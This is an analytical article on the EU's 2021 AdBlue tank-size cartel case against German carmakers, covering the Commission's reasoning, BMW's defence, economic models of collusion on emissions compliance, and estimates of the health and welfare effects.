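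The amount of AdBlue a car uses is an imperfect guide to how clean it is, though. BMW supplemented SCR with a catalyst that stores NOx, according to *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, the company's press release on the decision. Rebstock, BMW's spokesman, claims that this gave excellent results on the road while using less AdBlue than competitors' models. Rivals could not have judged such a car's emissions by the size of its tank. But the Commission also based its finding on the carmakers' signal that they would not do better than the standards required. That signal applied to emissions, whatever equipment a car used to control them.

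### Why each maker wanted a small tank

According to the Commission's summary, a small tank makes the car lighter, which lowers fuel consumption and CO2 emissions, and it leaves more room in the body for everything else.

Much of that room would otherwise come out of the boot. The news site Space War's *Cartel probe looms over German car industry* repeats *Der Spiegel*'s explanation that the carmakers wanted the space for golf bags or for profitable extras such as speaker systems. Better evidence that buyers care about boot space comes from Alé-Chilet and colleagues, who estimated from European sales that buyers would pay €231 to avoid losing the space taken by a tank large enough to meet the NOx limit. They also estimated that each extra litre of tank costs €42, on top of €687 for the SCR system. At that rate, fitting a 10-litre tank instead of a 20-litre one saves a maker about €420 per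 car.

The last motive, timing AdBlue refills to the annual service, conflicts with the June 2009 plan. Many people drive more than 10,000 km a year, and with an 8 to 10 litre tank they would have to refill between services. Small tanks would suit them only if filling stations sold AdBlue through pumps made for cars.

This probably explains why the carmakers called the small tank a medium-term aim. Rebstock says they wanted the oil companies to build such pumps, but that it became clear during the discussions that the pumps would not arrive soon. BMW therefore made its tanks much larger than the agreed size and put two in most of its vehicles.

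Each of these reasons explains why a carmaker would prefer a small tank for its own cars, but not why it would want its competitors to have small tanks too. When the Commission announced its preliminary charges in April 2019, it "did not explain how the companies might have profited", according to the Associated Press's *EU says BMW, Daimler, VW colluded to limit emissions tech* (2019), and it said that prices would not have been affected.

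### The charges of 2019 and the decision of 2021

Those preliminary charges covered more than tanks. The Commission suspected the carmakers of limiting the development and roll-out of SCR from 2006 to 2014, and of particle filters for petrol cars from 2009 to 2014. These filters catch fine particles from petrol exhaust, especially that of engines that inject fuel directly into the cylinder. Rebstock mentions a further allegation, that the carmakers had jointly developed software to restrict AdBlue dosing.

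The companies replied in writing in December 2019. BMW had first applied twice for access to documents, and the hearing officer, who oversees the parties' rights, refused both times, according to her final report, the European Commission's *Sprawozdanie końcowe urzędnika przeprowadzającego spotkanie wyjaśniające* (2021). The case that the carmakers settled in 2021 was much narrower. It covered conduct from June 2009 instead of 2006 and left out the petrol filters, and the Commission no longer objected to the joint software as such.

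The Commission said it had too little evidence on the filters to prove an infringement. It did not find that the carmakers had competed freely on them. BMW credits its own reply, saying the Commission withdrew the allegations on filters and dosing after reviewing it. Both explanations can be true, since BMW's reply may have shown that the evidence was weak.

The Commission's competition department explained what was wrong with the remaining conduct, an agreement on technical details, in its letter to the companies of the same date. The carmakers had coordinated tank sizes and refill ranges, which could restrict competition on those features and on NOx cleaning beyond the legal requirements. This could limit both the technical development of SCR and customers' choice. The Commission classified the conduct as a restriction by object under Article 101(1)(b), the part of the Treaty that covers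 technical development.

In the car case, the Commission treated clean exhaust as something companies compete on in its own right, as they do on price. In the truck judgment, by contrast, launch dates mattered because they revealed future prices. No earlier cartel decision had rested on technical development alone, so the Commission reduced the carmakers' fines.

The carmakers already had SCR and put it in their cars. Vestager's complaint was that they "possessed the technology" to go beyond the legal requirements but avoided competing on how fully they used it. On this broad reading, companies can limit "technical development" by agreeing on how far to exploit an existing technology, even if they do not suppress an invention.

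The Commission had considered a case of this type before. In October 2014 it sent charges to two chemical companies, Honeywell and DuPont, that had worked together on a new refrigerant for car air conditioning. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the Commission alleged that their cooperation had limited the supply of the refrigerant and related technical development. Three years later, after the complainants had withdrawn, the Commission closed the case without a decision.

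The agreement was a restriction by object, so it was unlawful even though the carmakers never fitted the small tanks. In its reply to the request for documents, the Commission wrote that it had condemned the conduct itself and had not examined actual effects on public health or the environment. Wolters Kluwer points out that the Commission also did not determine whether the cars met EU emission standards.

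### BMW's defence

BMW was the only one of the three that did not apply for leniency. In 2019 it said that the engineers' discussions were meant to improve exhaust technology and that the whole industry knew about them, the Associated Press reported. It denied making secret agreements or intending to harm customers.

Rebstock repeated most of this after the settlement. He said the companies wanted to give customers a convenient way to refill AdBlue, without which SCR could not have spread widely. He also said they had openly told the oil industry of this aim and raised it in the German and European carmakers' associations, and that the Commission had confirmed this. According to him, the talks had "no influence whatsoever" on BMW's product decisions. BMW conceded only "excessive transparency" about the tank size needed, the range and the average consumption.

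Openness helps BMW's reputation more than its legal position, since Article 101 applies whether or not an agreement is secret. Rebstock says only that the companies communicated their aims. An oil company that heard about plans for AdBlue pumps would not learn from them that the carmakers intended to clean exhaust no better than the law required.

The claim about product decisions has more support, because the Commission agreed that the actual tanks were much larger than planned. But a larger tank doesn't necessarily mean cleaner exhaust. An 8-litre tank that lasts 10,000 km and a 16-litre tank that lasts 20,000 km both supply 0.8 litres per 1,000 km. A maker could have doubled the tank to spare its customers a refill and still have used AdBlue at the rate assumed in 2009. No public evidence shows how BMW's engineers set the dose, or what they would have done without knowing their competitors'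 intentions, so it is unclear whether the talks influenced the company.

BMW's stated purpose is also plausible. An oil company deciding whether to install pumps wants to know how much AdBlue it will sell. But it does not need to know the tank size of each model, and the carmakers do not need to know each other's. The carmakers could have sent their forecasts to a third party that passed on only the total. The competition department explicitly left open the possibility of this kind of arrangement.

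### What the carmakers could still do together

In its letter, signed by Director-General Olivier Guersent, the department lists eight kinds of cooperation on SCR that it saw no reason to investigate further, and gives reasons for each.

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department saw no reason to investigate |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each maker enters its own data for each model; the shared platform as such does not appear to make SCR less effective |
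| Focused joint development on SCR with a liquid | Each maker may still develop and sell other kinds of SCR and other ways of removing NOx |
| Standardised the AdBlue filler neck | Drivers can use any bottle or pump, which saves money; no apparent harm to cleaning |
| Wrote requirement sheets for parts of the system | The sheets set minimum quality, and each maker may ask for more; no apparent limit on cleaning |
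| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers can sell one fluid for all these cars; no apparent harm to cleaning |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill in time | Buyers do not appear to choose a car by its warnings; a common system helps those who change cars |
| Discussed a supply network for AdBlue | Makers need one in order to sell SCR cars, provided they share demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
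| Prepared common positions on future emission laws | They may try to influence legislation, provided they do not use the talks to coordinate their conduct in the market |

The most surprising item is the dosing software, because it controls how much AdBlue a car injects and therefore how well it cleans its exhaust. According to BMW, the software had also been one of the main allegations in 2019. But the software platform can't set a dose until a maker enters figures for a particular engine. Using the same program, one maker can enter values that produce a generous dose and another can enter values that barely meet the limit. The makers shared the cost of writing the software, but each decided separately how well its cars would clean their exhaust.

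The same distinction appears in the requirement sheets, which tell a supplier what a part must be able to do. If five makers agree on a minimum standard for a part, any of them can still order a better one. In June 2009 the carmakers instead set a maximum by agreeing on a small tank and signalling that none of them would go beyond the legal standard.

Most of the department's reasons concern whether each company remains free to do better than the group, and whether the thing they share affects how well the system cleans the exhaust. The filler neck is acceptable because its shape does not affect cleaning. The software does affect it, but each maker sets its own dose. The tank agreement is a problem on both points, because the size of the tank and the distance between refills limit the AdBlue available for cleaning, and the carmakers had told each other that they would not use their freedom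 to do better.

Breaking an unlawful agreement does not make it lawful, so BMW could not defend itself by arguing that it had remained free to fit larger tanks and had done so. The Commission also did not need to show that the makers had bound themselves. It described their conduct as "agreements or concerted practices", and companies can take part in a concerted practice without promising each other anything.

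Alé-Chilet and colleagues also distinguish this cartel from ordinary technical standard-setting. The gain to society from a standard depends mainly on whether companies coordinate at all, while in the car case it also depends on what they choose. Drivers benefit from a common filler neck almost regardless of its exact shape, but a common tank size may help or harm people who breathe the exhaust, depending on whether it is 30 litres or 8.

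The last three items in the letter raise different issues. A common system of refill warnings is acceptable partly because the warnings don't sway buyers, so makers weren't competing on them. For the supply network, the issue is how much the companies reveal. If rivals see an individual maker's forecast of AdBlue demand, they can divide it by that maker's expected sales to estimate how much each car will use. They can infer much less from a combined total for the industry.

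The carmakers are allowed to lobby the EU together to leave the NOx limit where it is, but they are not allowed to agree among themselves to clean exhaust no further than the limit requires. This may seem odd to anyone mainly concerned about pollution, since the lobbying could affect the exhaust of every new diesel in Europe. But when the companies lobby, legislators still make the decision and can hear from other people, whereas an agreement among the companies replaces the judgment of legislators and the market with their own.

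### Whether the decision deters useful cooperation

Lawyers disagreed about how clear a line the case had drawn. Wolters Kluwer called the line clear, saying that companies may cooperate but may not limit the full potential of any technology. Cleary Gottlieb thought it "not straightforward" to separate cooperation that restricts competition from cooperation that spurs innovation. Reed Smith, writing in *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021) before the letter was public, hoped the letter would clarify the "antitrust grey areas".

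Vestager's phrase about full potential is too broad to serve as a rule. No carmaker uses SCR to its full potential, because every extra litre of AdBlue adds expense or weight, or takes up space. A company does nothing wrong by choosing a small tank on its own for these reasons, but agreeing on the size with competitors is an offence.

Even with a better rule, companies have some reason to be nervous. In the same series of meetings, the same engineers did work that the Commission did not object to and reached an agreement that it punished as a cartel. To an engineer, tank size can look like one more dimension to standardise, like the width of the filler neck. A cautious legal department might keep its engineers away from such meetings altogether, and then nobody would write the useful standards.

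Vestager tried to address this concern. According to the news service MLex, she said the letter would also serve as guidance for companies outside the cartel, and gave standardisation and quality standards as examples of what they could do. In remarks that Ashurst quotes, she added that EU rules "do not stand in the way" of cooperation on research and product development that promotes competition.

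Companies can take only limited comfort from the letter, which gives the views of the competition department and is not a Commission decision. The department wrote that it saw no reason to investigate based on the information it had, and it cleared the dosing platform only "as such". It may also have been too generous in accepting the joint focus on liquid SCR because each maker remained free to develop alternatives. It did not say whether any of them did. When rivals pool their research on one approach, each risks less by neglecting alternatives, even if none has promised to neglect them.

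The decision appears to have taken away nothing useful. The companies could keep the common nozzle, the fluid standard, the shared software and the plans for a supply network, and only had to stop telling each other how large their tanks would be and how clean they intended to make their cars. Alé-Chilet and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups' tank costs and those of other carmakers, which suggests that coordinating had not made the tanks cheaper to build.

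## Why rivals can gain by agreeing to clean less

If buyers will not pay for cleaner exhaust, a carmaker that fits large AdBlue tanks loses customers because its cars are more expensive and less roomy. Its rivals should welcome this, yet the German carmakers spent five years trying to agree on small tanks.

In a 2026 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Alé-Chilet and colleagues argue that rivals can gain from such an agreement because breaking the emissions limit together is less risky than breaking it alone. Rivals can also gain if, rather than being indifferent, some buyers want a cleaner vehicle, because an agreement then spares the companies the expense of keeping up with one another.

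### The decision to join

In the model of Alé-Chilet and colleagues, each firm chooses how thoroughly to clean its exhaust. Its variable profit (sales revenue minus the costs of making the cars it sells) falls when it cleans more and rises when its competitors do. A firm that misses the limit also faces an expected noncompliance penalty:

expected penalty = chance of inspection × loss if caught

The loss includes fines, legal costs and damage to the firm's reputation. The authority can see what equipment a car carries but not whether that equipment cleans well enough, so a violation may go unnoticed. A firm that meets the limit already has an expected penalty of zero, so cleaning beyond the limit would only reduce its profit, and no firm in the model does so.

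Now suppose that a group of firms considers a plan under which all of them clean less. The plan goes ahead only if every member accepts it. Joining carries a risk of its own, because a competition authority may find out, and the model counts this as an expected antitrust penalty. A firm joins if it does at least as well under the plan as it would if everyone decided separately. This is its participation constraint:

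profit together − penalty together − antitrust penalty ≥ profit apart − penalty apart

All penalties here are expected penalties. "Together" means every member follows the plan, and "apart" means each firm makes its own best choice given what the others do.

The paper's main theoretical result, Proposition 1, concerns any firm that accepts a plan to clean less. Such a firm must expect a smaller noncompliance penalty if the others cut back with it than if it cuts back alone. The proof starts from the meaning of "apart". Since each firm has already made its best choice, none can do better by cutting back to the planned level alone:

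profit apart − penalty apart ≥ profit alone − penalty alone

So joining the plan is at least as good as staying apart, and staying apart is at least as good as cutting back alone. Putting the two inequalities together and rearranging gives:

penalty alone − penalty together ≥ profit alone − profit together + antitrust penalty

The right-hand side is positive because a firm that cuts back alone earns more than one that cuts back together with its rivals. The lone firm takes customers from rivals whose vehicles still carry the bulky, expensive equipment. The left-hand side must therefore be positive too, so the penalty is smaller when the firms cut back together.

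The proposition relies on penalties inferred from the firms' behaviour, because nobody observed what the carmakers expected to lose if an authority caught them. The inference also holds only if the agreement led them to clean less than they otherwise would have, which BMW denies.

### An example with two makers

Suppose two car makers can each fit large tanks, which meet the emissions limit, or small tanks, which do not. If both fit large tanks, each earns 100. If only one fits small tanks, it earns 120 and its rival earns 85. If both fit small tanks, each earns 108, because the cars are cheaper to build and have more boot space.

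A maker that cheats alone has a 40% chance of getting caught and would then lose 75, so its expected penalty is 30. If both cheat, the chance falls to 10% and the loss to 50, for an expected penalty of 5. Each maker's payoff, after the expected penalty, is then:

| A maker's own choice | Rival fits large tanks | Rival fits small tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Large tanks | 100 | 85 |
| Small tanks | 120 − 30 = 90 | 108 − 5 = 103 |

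If both firms start with large tanks, neither will switch alone, because it would get 90 instead of 100. If they switch together, each gets 103, a gain of 3, so any expected antitrust penalty above 3 stops the agreement. A one-in-ten chance of a fine of 40 would be enough. The environmental authority's expected penalty, by contrast, has dropped by 25. A small antitrust threat can prevent the agreement because it only has to outweigh the firms' small gain over behaving honestly.

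Alé-Chilet and colleagues suspect that the German carmakers put their expected antitrust penalty at about zero, because the carmakers kept written records of their coordination. That is plausible, since the case was the first of its kind and engineers who discussed tank sizes may not have thought of themselves as a cartel.

The example also shows that an agreement to cheat is worth making only if the penalty is lower when both makers cheat than when one does. If the penalty were the same in both cases and below 20, each maker would cheat without an agreement, because cheating alone would earn it more than 100. If it were the same and above 20, neither would cheat alone, but cheating together would leave each with less than 88, so both would do better by staying honest.

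With a constant penalty, the makers might even want to agree to clean more. At a penalty of 10, both would choose small tanks and end up with 98 each, when they could have had 100 each with large tanks. In an appendix, Alé-Chilet and colleagues prove more generally that when one firm's cleaning affects its rivals' profits but not their penalties, firms that collude will raise their cleaning above the competitive level. They agree to clean less only if the effect on penalties outweighs the effect on profits.

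### Why cheating together may be safer

Shared blame is one reason for a lower penalty. A carmaker caught in a scandal loses fewer sales if several competitors are caught too, because its buyers have fewer makers with clean reputations to switch to. Alé-Chilet and colleagues simulated such a scandal and found that the damage to each of the three German groups would be 22% to 43% smaller if all three were caught.

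Authorities may also go easier on a whole industry than on one company. National governments enforce the EU limits, and the German car industry employs 11% of the country's manufacturing workers. Punishing every large German carmaker at once could do serious economic harm, so a government might impose light penalties or decline to investigate.

Agreeing to cheat also removes the honest competitor who might complain. In the example, a maker that keeps its large tanks while its rival fits small ones loses 15, so it has a motive to report the rival and perhaps to sue for damages. Once it has fitted small tanks too, a complaint would expose its own cars. The three German groups compete closely for the same buyers, so each would have been likely to complain if another had cheated alone. By the study's estimate, between a quarter and a half of the lone cheater's gain would have come from the other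 two.

Finally, a cleaner car gives the authority something to compare the others with. An inspector who does not know how much AdBlue an engine needs can still see that one maker's tanks are half the size of everyone else's, but has no such clue if every maker fits small tanks. Economists call regulation by comparison "yardstick competition". Alé-Chilet and colleagues cite evidence that inspectors at the US Environmental Protection Agency work this way, auditing firms more intensively when they look less compliant than similar ones. *Der Spiegel* made a similar point in its 2017 article on the German carmakers, saying that a single company with larger tanks would have led the authorities to ask why its cars needed so much more AdBlue.

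Makers that cheat together may be less likely to be caught because none of them stands out, although a single investigation could then expose them all. The discovery of Volkswagen's defeat device in the United States suggests that the first effect is stronger. According to Alé-Chilet and colleagues, Volkswagen stood out there, and independent investigators wanted to know how it had managed to sell clean diesels when American makers had not. In Europe, almost every maker sold diesels that broke the limit on the road, and the regulator did not investigate even when outside researchers raised doubts. Still, one scandal on each side of the Atlantic is thin evidence. The study also covers only one cartel, so it cannot measure how much each of the three reasons contributed.

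The agreement covered only three groups, and 21 other carmakers sold cars in the markets studied. Any of them could have complained about the three or sold cleaner cars for regulators to compare with theirs. But once the German groups had chosen small tanks, an outsider with large tanks would have lost sales to them, while one with small tanks would have shared much of their protection from penalties. The German groups had also sold a few cars with SCR since 2009, well before Euro 6 took effect, and Alé-Chilet and colleagues suggest that the rest of the industry could tell from the small tanks in these cars what to expect. On this account, an agreement among three companies could lead a whole market into noncompliance without the other carmakers joining it.

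Environmental authorities can try to undo these advantages. The study suggests fines that rise with the number of violators where there is proof of a conspiracy, and incentives for firms that reveal noncompliance, similar to leniency for cartel members. It also suggests that inspectors consider whether uniform equipment across an industry might result from a joint plan, rather than being reassured by the similarity alone.

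### Who would break the agreement

Each member of a price cartel can earn more by secretly undercutting the others, so the members have to watch one another and punish anyone who cheats. The tank agreement in the example does not have this problem. The makers need an agreement to move to small tanks together, but after that neither gains by going back alone. If one maker returned to large tanks while its rival kept small ones, its payoff would fall from 103 to 85.

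The makers may keep fitting small tanks even after the agreement leaves both worse off. Suppose enforcement improves and the expected penalty for cheating together rises from 5 to 15. Each maker now gets 93, less than the 100 it would get if both fitted large tanks. But a maker that switched to large tanks alone would get only 85, so neither would switch by itself unless the penalty exceeded 23.

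The agreement's stability depends on several assumptions, the most fragile being that a maker can choose between only two tank sizes. A medium tank might cut its profit from 108 to 106 and its expected penalty from 5 to 1. The maker would then get 105 instead of 103, so it would have a reason to exceed the agreed size. The agreement can also fail if an honest maker stands to gain from its rival's disgrace. If a maker expected to gain more than 18 from damages or from customers leaving its rival, it would do better to go back to large tanks.

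The German carmakers seem to have felt some of this temptation. According to a 2011 internal report, Euro 6 would require large tanks because AdBlue consumption would rise by 50%. In a May 2014 email, someone at Audi warned that the makers might need to adopt bigger tanks at considerable cost. Alé-Chilet and colleagues conclude from such messages that individual makers had a reason to fit larger tanks on their own. They suggest that the group could have discouraged members from doing so by threatening to exclude them from future joint research, but they had no data to test this.

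A member can also leave the cartel by reporting it. The first to report can escape the antitrust fine, but it gives up the gains it expected from working with the others and may reveal its own environmental violation. In the example, a maker that reports saves an expected antitrust penalty of at most 3. If its report leads the environmental authority to discover the small tanks, it pays the full 50 instead of an expected 5. Silence is therefore attractive while the violation is likely to stay hidden, but a maker has much less to lose by reporting once the authorities are about to discover it anyway.

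### When some buyers want a cleaner vehicle

The model changes if cleaner exhaust attracts customers. Suppose two makers both meet the limit, so neither risks a penalty, and each earns 100. Cleaning beyond the limit costs a maker 5 but wins it 15 in business from a rival that does not.

| A maker's own choice | Rival only meets the limit | Rival goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Only meets the limit | 100 | 85 |
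| Goes beyond it | 110 | 95 |

Each maker cleans more than the limit requires, whatever its rival does. Both pay for the extra cleaning, neither wins customers from the other, and each ends up with 95. If they agree to stop at the limit, each gets back to 100. They gain here because they no longer have to match each other. The agreement harms buyers who would have liked a cleaner vehicle, as well as people who breathe the exhaust.

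This agreement needs policing, because either maker can earn 110 by breaking it. In that respect it resembles a price cartel.

Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, worked out a fuller version. Two firms first decide how much to invest in making their products more sustainable, for which buyers will pay extra, and then decide how much to produce. When the firms compete throughout, each invests:

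4A ÷ [r(2 − g)(2 + g)² − 4]

When they agree on the investment but still compete on output, each invests:

2A ÷ [r(2 + g)² − 2]

Here A is the highest price the product could fetch without any investment, less the cost of making it. The number r sets how expensive it is to invest, and g, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how closely the two products compete. The second amount is always smaller. The paper also considers firms that fix only their output, and firms that fix both. With A = 100, r = 2 and g = 0.5, its formulas give these results for each firm:

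| What the firms agree on | Investment | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1 | 50.8 | 1,850 |
| Investment only | 19.0 | 47.6 | 1,905 |
| Output only | 33.3 | 44.4 | 1,852 |
| Investment and output | 20.0 | 40.0 | 2,000 |

The units are arbitrary, but the ranking in the investment column holds for any values the model allows. Investment is lowest when firms agree on investment alone, and highest when they fix output alone. Firms that cannot compete through output invest more in better products to win customers. With these numbers, that extra investment uses up nearly all they gain by restricting output, so their profit hardly rises unless they also agree on investment.

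*A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars* (Fershtman and Pakes, 1999) also found that firms which collude on price can offer more and better products. In their model, buyers gain more from this than they lose through higher prices. So collusion on price and collusion on quality can have opposite effects on products, and members of a cartel that covers only prices may compete harder on everything else.

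Schinkel and Spiegel's model has an important exception, in which an agreement on investment leads firms to invest more than they would in competition. Sometimes one firm's investment improves the whole industry's reputation, because buyers hear that products have become cleaner but are not sure whose. Each firm is then tempted to let the other pay, and if the spillover is large enough, an agreement raises investment. With g = 0.5, this happens when each unit of a firm's investment adds more than a quarter as much value to its rival's product as to its own.

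The basic model treats investment as a one-off cost, like that of designing a catalyst. But some investments, such as a larger AdBlue tank, also add to the cost of every car. The later discussion paper *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare* extends the analysis to investments that change the cost of each unit, and finds that agreements on sustainability still reduce investment.

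*Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) examined the patents of 7,060 car-industry companies across 25 countries. Companies exposed to buyers with stronger environmental attitudes developed more clean technology, and the effect was larger where competition was strong. The study did not examine cartels, but it suggests that buyers' preferences encourage clean technology more when companies have to compete for those buyers.

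### Over-fulfilment and launch dates

The Commission's theory of the car case fits the second account. In the press release reprinted by EUbusiness, the Commission treated cleaning beyond the legal limit as something that matters to customers. If no customer cared, there would have been no competition of this kind to restrict. In the model of noncompliance, firms never clean beyond the limit even when they decide separately, so an agreement not to do so would be pointless.

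Alé-Chilet and colleagues doubt that buyers cared. They found no statistically significant willingness to pay for a larger tank, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. They point out that carmakers could have sold SCR as an optional extra years earlier if there had been a market for it, but installed it widely only in response to Euro 6. Dealers did not usually display tank sizes, and garages were meant to refill the tanks.

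They also think the Commission's theory is hard to reconcile with road tests, in which most of the diesels exceeded the emissions limit. An agreement not to clean more than the law required seems to imply that the companies were meeting the legal standard. The paper's explanation is that the Commission enforces competition law and leaves it to member states to decide whether a car complies with the emissions rules. The Commission was therefore able to prove an infringement without ruling on compliance.

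The two sides also define compliance differently. Alé-Chilet and colleagues count a car as compliant only if it meets the limit on the road, but regulators tested cars only in the laboratory throughout the cartel's life. Extra AdBlue that made a car cleaner on the road could therefore count as over-fulfilment under the laboratory test, even if it only brought the car closer to meeting the limit on the road.

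The noncompliance model assumes that firms already know everything relevant about one another. It therefore doesn't account for how collusion removes uncertainty about rivals' plans, a benefit that was central to the Commission's case. This benefit gives carmakers a reason to talk even if only a few buyers care about exhaust.

The truck makers' launch dates fit the second account much better. A maker that sells the older model until the deadline is obeying the law, so it has no penalty for noncompliance to reduce. *A (Green) Switch in Time Saves Nine* (Dielen, Bougette and Charlier) therefore treats the conduct as coordination on when to comply, and studies the pollution that followed.

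It is less certain whether enough hauliers wanted the cleaner trucks early. Scania said hardly any did, but the early orders for Euro IV and V trucks and Germany's toll discounts suggest there was some demand. Even where demand was weak, a common date helped the makers protect the surcharge they hoped to collect.

The truck makers were also colluding on prices, which made an agreement on launch dates more valuable. If collusion keeps the profit on each truck high, a maker gains more from each customer it wins by launching early, and its rivals lose more. Makers that fix prices but not launch dates may spend the extra profit racing to launch first. Schinkel and Spiegel's model covers investment in quality, not timing, but the incentive is similar.

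The fax about Euro IV and the quarrel over an early launch suggest that the truck makers were tempted to break their pact. The carmakers' behaviour is harder to interpret. They fitted much larger tanks than they had discussed, perhaps because cleaner exhaust won customers or because a somewhat bigger tank lowered the risk of a penalty. Or they may simply have wanted to spare drivers a refill, which is the reason Rebstock gives for BMW.

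## What the agreements did to emissions, buyers and prices

The Commission treated both cartels as restrictions by object, so it never measured their effects. Economists and national courts have since estimated the effects on car emissions and truck prices, but have made little progress on whether cleaner trucks arrived late.

### How far the cars exceeded the limit

Most of the evidence on cars comes from the empirical half of the study by Alé-Chilet and colleagues. They collected registrations, prices and specifications of new cars from 2007 to 2018 in Germany, the UK, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, which make up about 90% of the European market. They added tank sizes from ADAC, a German motoring association, and about a thousand road tests that the company Emissions Analytics ran between 2011 and 2020.

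The detailed figures here come from the paper's October 2024 revision, which has the same abstract as the version published in January 2026. Figures in earlier drafts can differ widely. In a January 2022 draft, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the German groups gained €0.68 billion to €2.83 billion from colluding, compared with €0.20 billion to €0.41 billion in the October 2024 revision.

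The study converts tank sizes into dosages by assuming that a car covers 20,000 km and gets one AdBlue refill each year. The average SCR car had a 16-litre tank, enough for a dosage of 1.7%. Engineering studies suggest that a car needs about 3% to meet the Euro 6 limit on the road, which would take a tank of almost 30 litres. By that standard, 99% of the models had too small a tank. If 2% were enough, two-thirds of the models would still have had too small a tank.

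The road tests also show a large shortfall, though the relevant sample is only 84 SCR cars approved for Euro 6 under the old laboratory cycle. On average they emitted three times the NOx limit, and 74% of them exceeded it. Individual cars ranged from 12% of the limit to nearly 14 times the limit.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues also compared the three German groups with other makers. Among cars approved under the old cycle, the German groups' dosages were about 8% lower, after adjusting for differences such as engine size, power and weight. But among cars approved under the newer, more realistic cycle, the German groups' dosages were higher. Across both cycles, without those adjustments, the gap shrinks to 2% and is no longer statistically significant.

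### Two versions of a market without the agreement

Carmakers might have fitted small tanks anyway, so the shortfall alone doesn't show the agreement's effect. To estimate that effect, Alé-Chilet and colleagues built two counterfactuals, reconstructions of what the makers would have done without the agreement.

In the first case, the whole industry would have complied with the limit. The study infers this from the tanks chosen by carmakers outside the agreement, which presumably picked the sizes that suited them best. If one of these carmakers could have fitted a slightly larger tank at a cost of €5 million in lost profit but chose not to, it must have expected the larger tank to save it no more than about €5 million in penalties. The study uses 69 such choices, each for one generation of a model, to estimate how fast expected penalties fall as a maker raises its AdBlue dosage. The estimates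 also suggest that a maker has more to lose by using too little AdBlue when its rivals clean their exhaust more thoroughly.

The study then assumes that the German groups faced the same penalties as everyone else, and calculates what all the makers would have chosen independently. Each would have wanted to enlarge its tanks until its cars met the limit.

In the second, more modest counterfactual, the outsiders keep the tanks they had and the German groups match them. This raises the German groups' median dosage from 1.5% to 2.1%, which requires tanks about five litres larger. The industry still exceeds the limit, but by less.

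For each version, the study simulates the market with the larger tanks. Every extra litre adds €42 to the car's cost and takes up almost a litre of boot space. Makers then set new prices and buyers choose again, based on preferences the study estimated from actual sales. Total car sales hardly change, so nearly all the extra pollution under the agreement comes from each car polluting more.

The pollution estimate is based on the road tests, in which each additional litre of tank capacity was associated with about 7.7 milligrams less NOx per kilometre. A car with a tank 13 litres too small therefore emits about 100 milligrams more per kilometre, or 2 kg more a year. The study values the damage to health at the equivalent of about €71 per kilogram and adds it up over a car's 14-year life, discounting future harm by about 6% a year.

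| Effect of the agreement, in € billion | Compared with a smaller shortfall | Compared with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Profits of the three German groups | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| Profits of other carmakers | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Benefit to car buyers | +0.52 | +1.97 |
| Damage to health from NOx | −2.18 | −7.89 |
| Net effect | −1.57 | −5.57 |

These totals are the welfare loss of €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion that Alé-Chilet and colleagues report in the published abstract.

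This cartel appears to have benefited its customers, unlike a price cartel, which takes money from them. Buyers got roomier cars that were cheaper to build, a gain worth €332 per SCR car compared with full compliance. The damage to health was about €1,330 per SCR car. Most of it fell on people who had no part in the sale, although buyers were exposed to the pollution too.

Other carmakers lost a little because the German diesels became more attractive. Their loss is smaller in the comparison with full compliance, which also counts what they gained because the agreement let them get away with small tanks of their own. Once the German groups had small tanks, the other makers' gains from following, each measured against being the only maker to comply, total €327 million.

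### How much of the loss the agreement caused

Both counterfactuals are open to doubt. The one with full compliance depends on how makers would behave near the limit, but almost no car in the data had a tank large enough for a 3% dosage. The study therefore extrapolates from 69 observations to well beyond the range observed for any maker. When Alé-Chilet and colleagues tried other versions of the penalty equation, the results were statistically imprecise.

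The assumption of equal penalties is also doubtful, because the same study suggests that Germany may have been unwilling to punish its own car industry. If the German groups expected lighter penalties than a foreign rival would face, they might have fitted small tanks without any agreement, and the agreement's true effect would be smaller than the study's upper figure.

The modest counterfactual is meant to capture the least that the agreement plausibly did, but the true effect could be smaller. The counterfactual raises the median dosage by 40%, from 1.5% to 2.1%. After adjustment for the cars' characteristics, however, the German groups were only about 8% below the others. Closing that gap would take one to two extra litres of tank, not five. Some of the larger, unadjusted gap may reflect the kinds of cars the Germans sold. If BMW is right that the talks had no influence on its products,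 its share of the effect is zero.

The tanks ranged from 8 litres to nearly 39. The agreement could still have made many of them smaller than they would otherwise have been, but nobody can tell from the sizes alone.

A further problem is that most of the cars in question came after the infringement ended in October 2014. The German groups launched an average of 12 SCR models a year before 2014 and 137 a year afterwards. For the agreement to have caused the later cars' emissions, it must still have influenced their designs. Carmakers fix a car's layout years before launch, so this is quite likely for a model launched in 2015, but less likely for one designed after the talks had failed.

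Defeat devices also complicate the estimate. If the software cuts the AdBlue dose outside the laboratory, a car can emit excess NOx even with a large tank. An unknown part of the excess NOx therefore comes from the software, and bigger tanks would not have prevented it.

The study attributes only part of the excess emissions to small tanks. The tested cars exceeded the limit by about 160 milligrams per kilometre on average, and the missing 13 litres account for about 100 of those at the estimated rate. This rate comes from comparing 90 cars with different tank sizes. Makers that choose larger tanks may also program more generous doses, so the estimate may include some of the software's effect. It is also imprecise, at 7.7 milligrams per kilometre for each litre, with a standard error of 3.6. The study's confidence interval for the larger loss, €3.80 billion to €6.63 billion, reflects uncertainty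 about demand and costs but not about this rate.

Still, the conclusion that small tanks did more harm than good is fairly robust. Even if each litre of AdBlue removed only a third as much NOx as estimated, the damage would slightly outweigh the gains in both comparisons. The study also leaves out ozone and damage to crops, counting only the health effects of fine particles formed from NOx. One variation accounts for cars burning more diesel on the road than their official ratings suggest, and so needing more AdBlue to comply. The net loss then rises to €9.57 billion.

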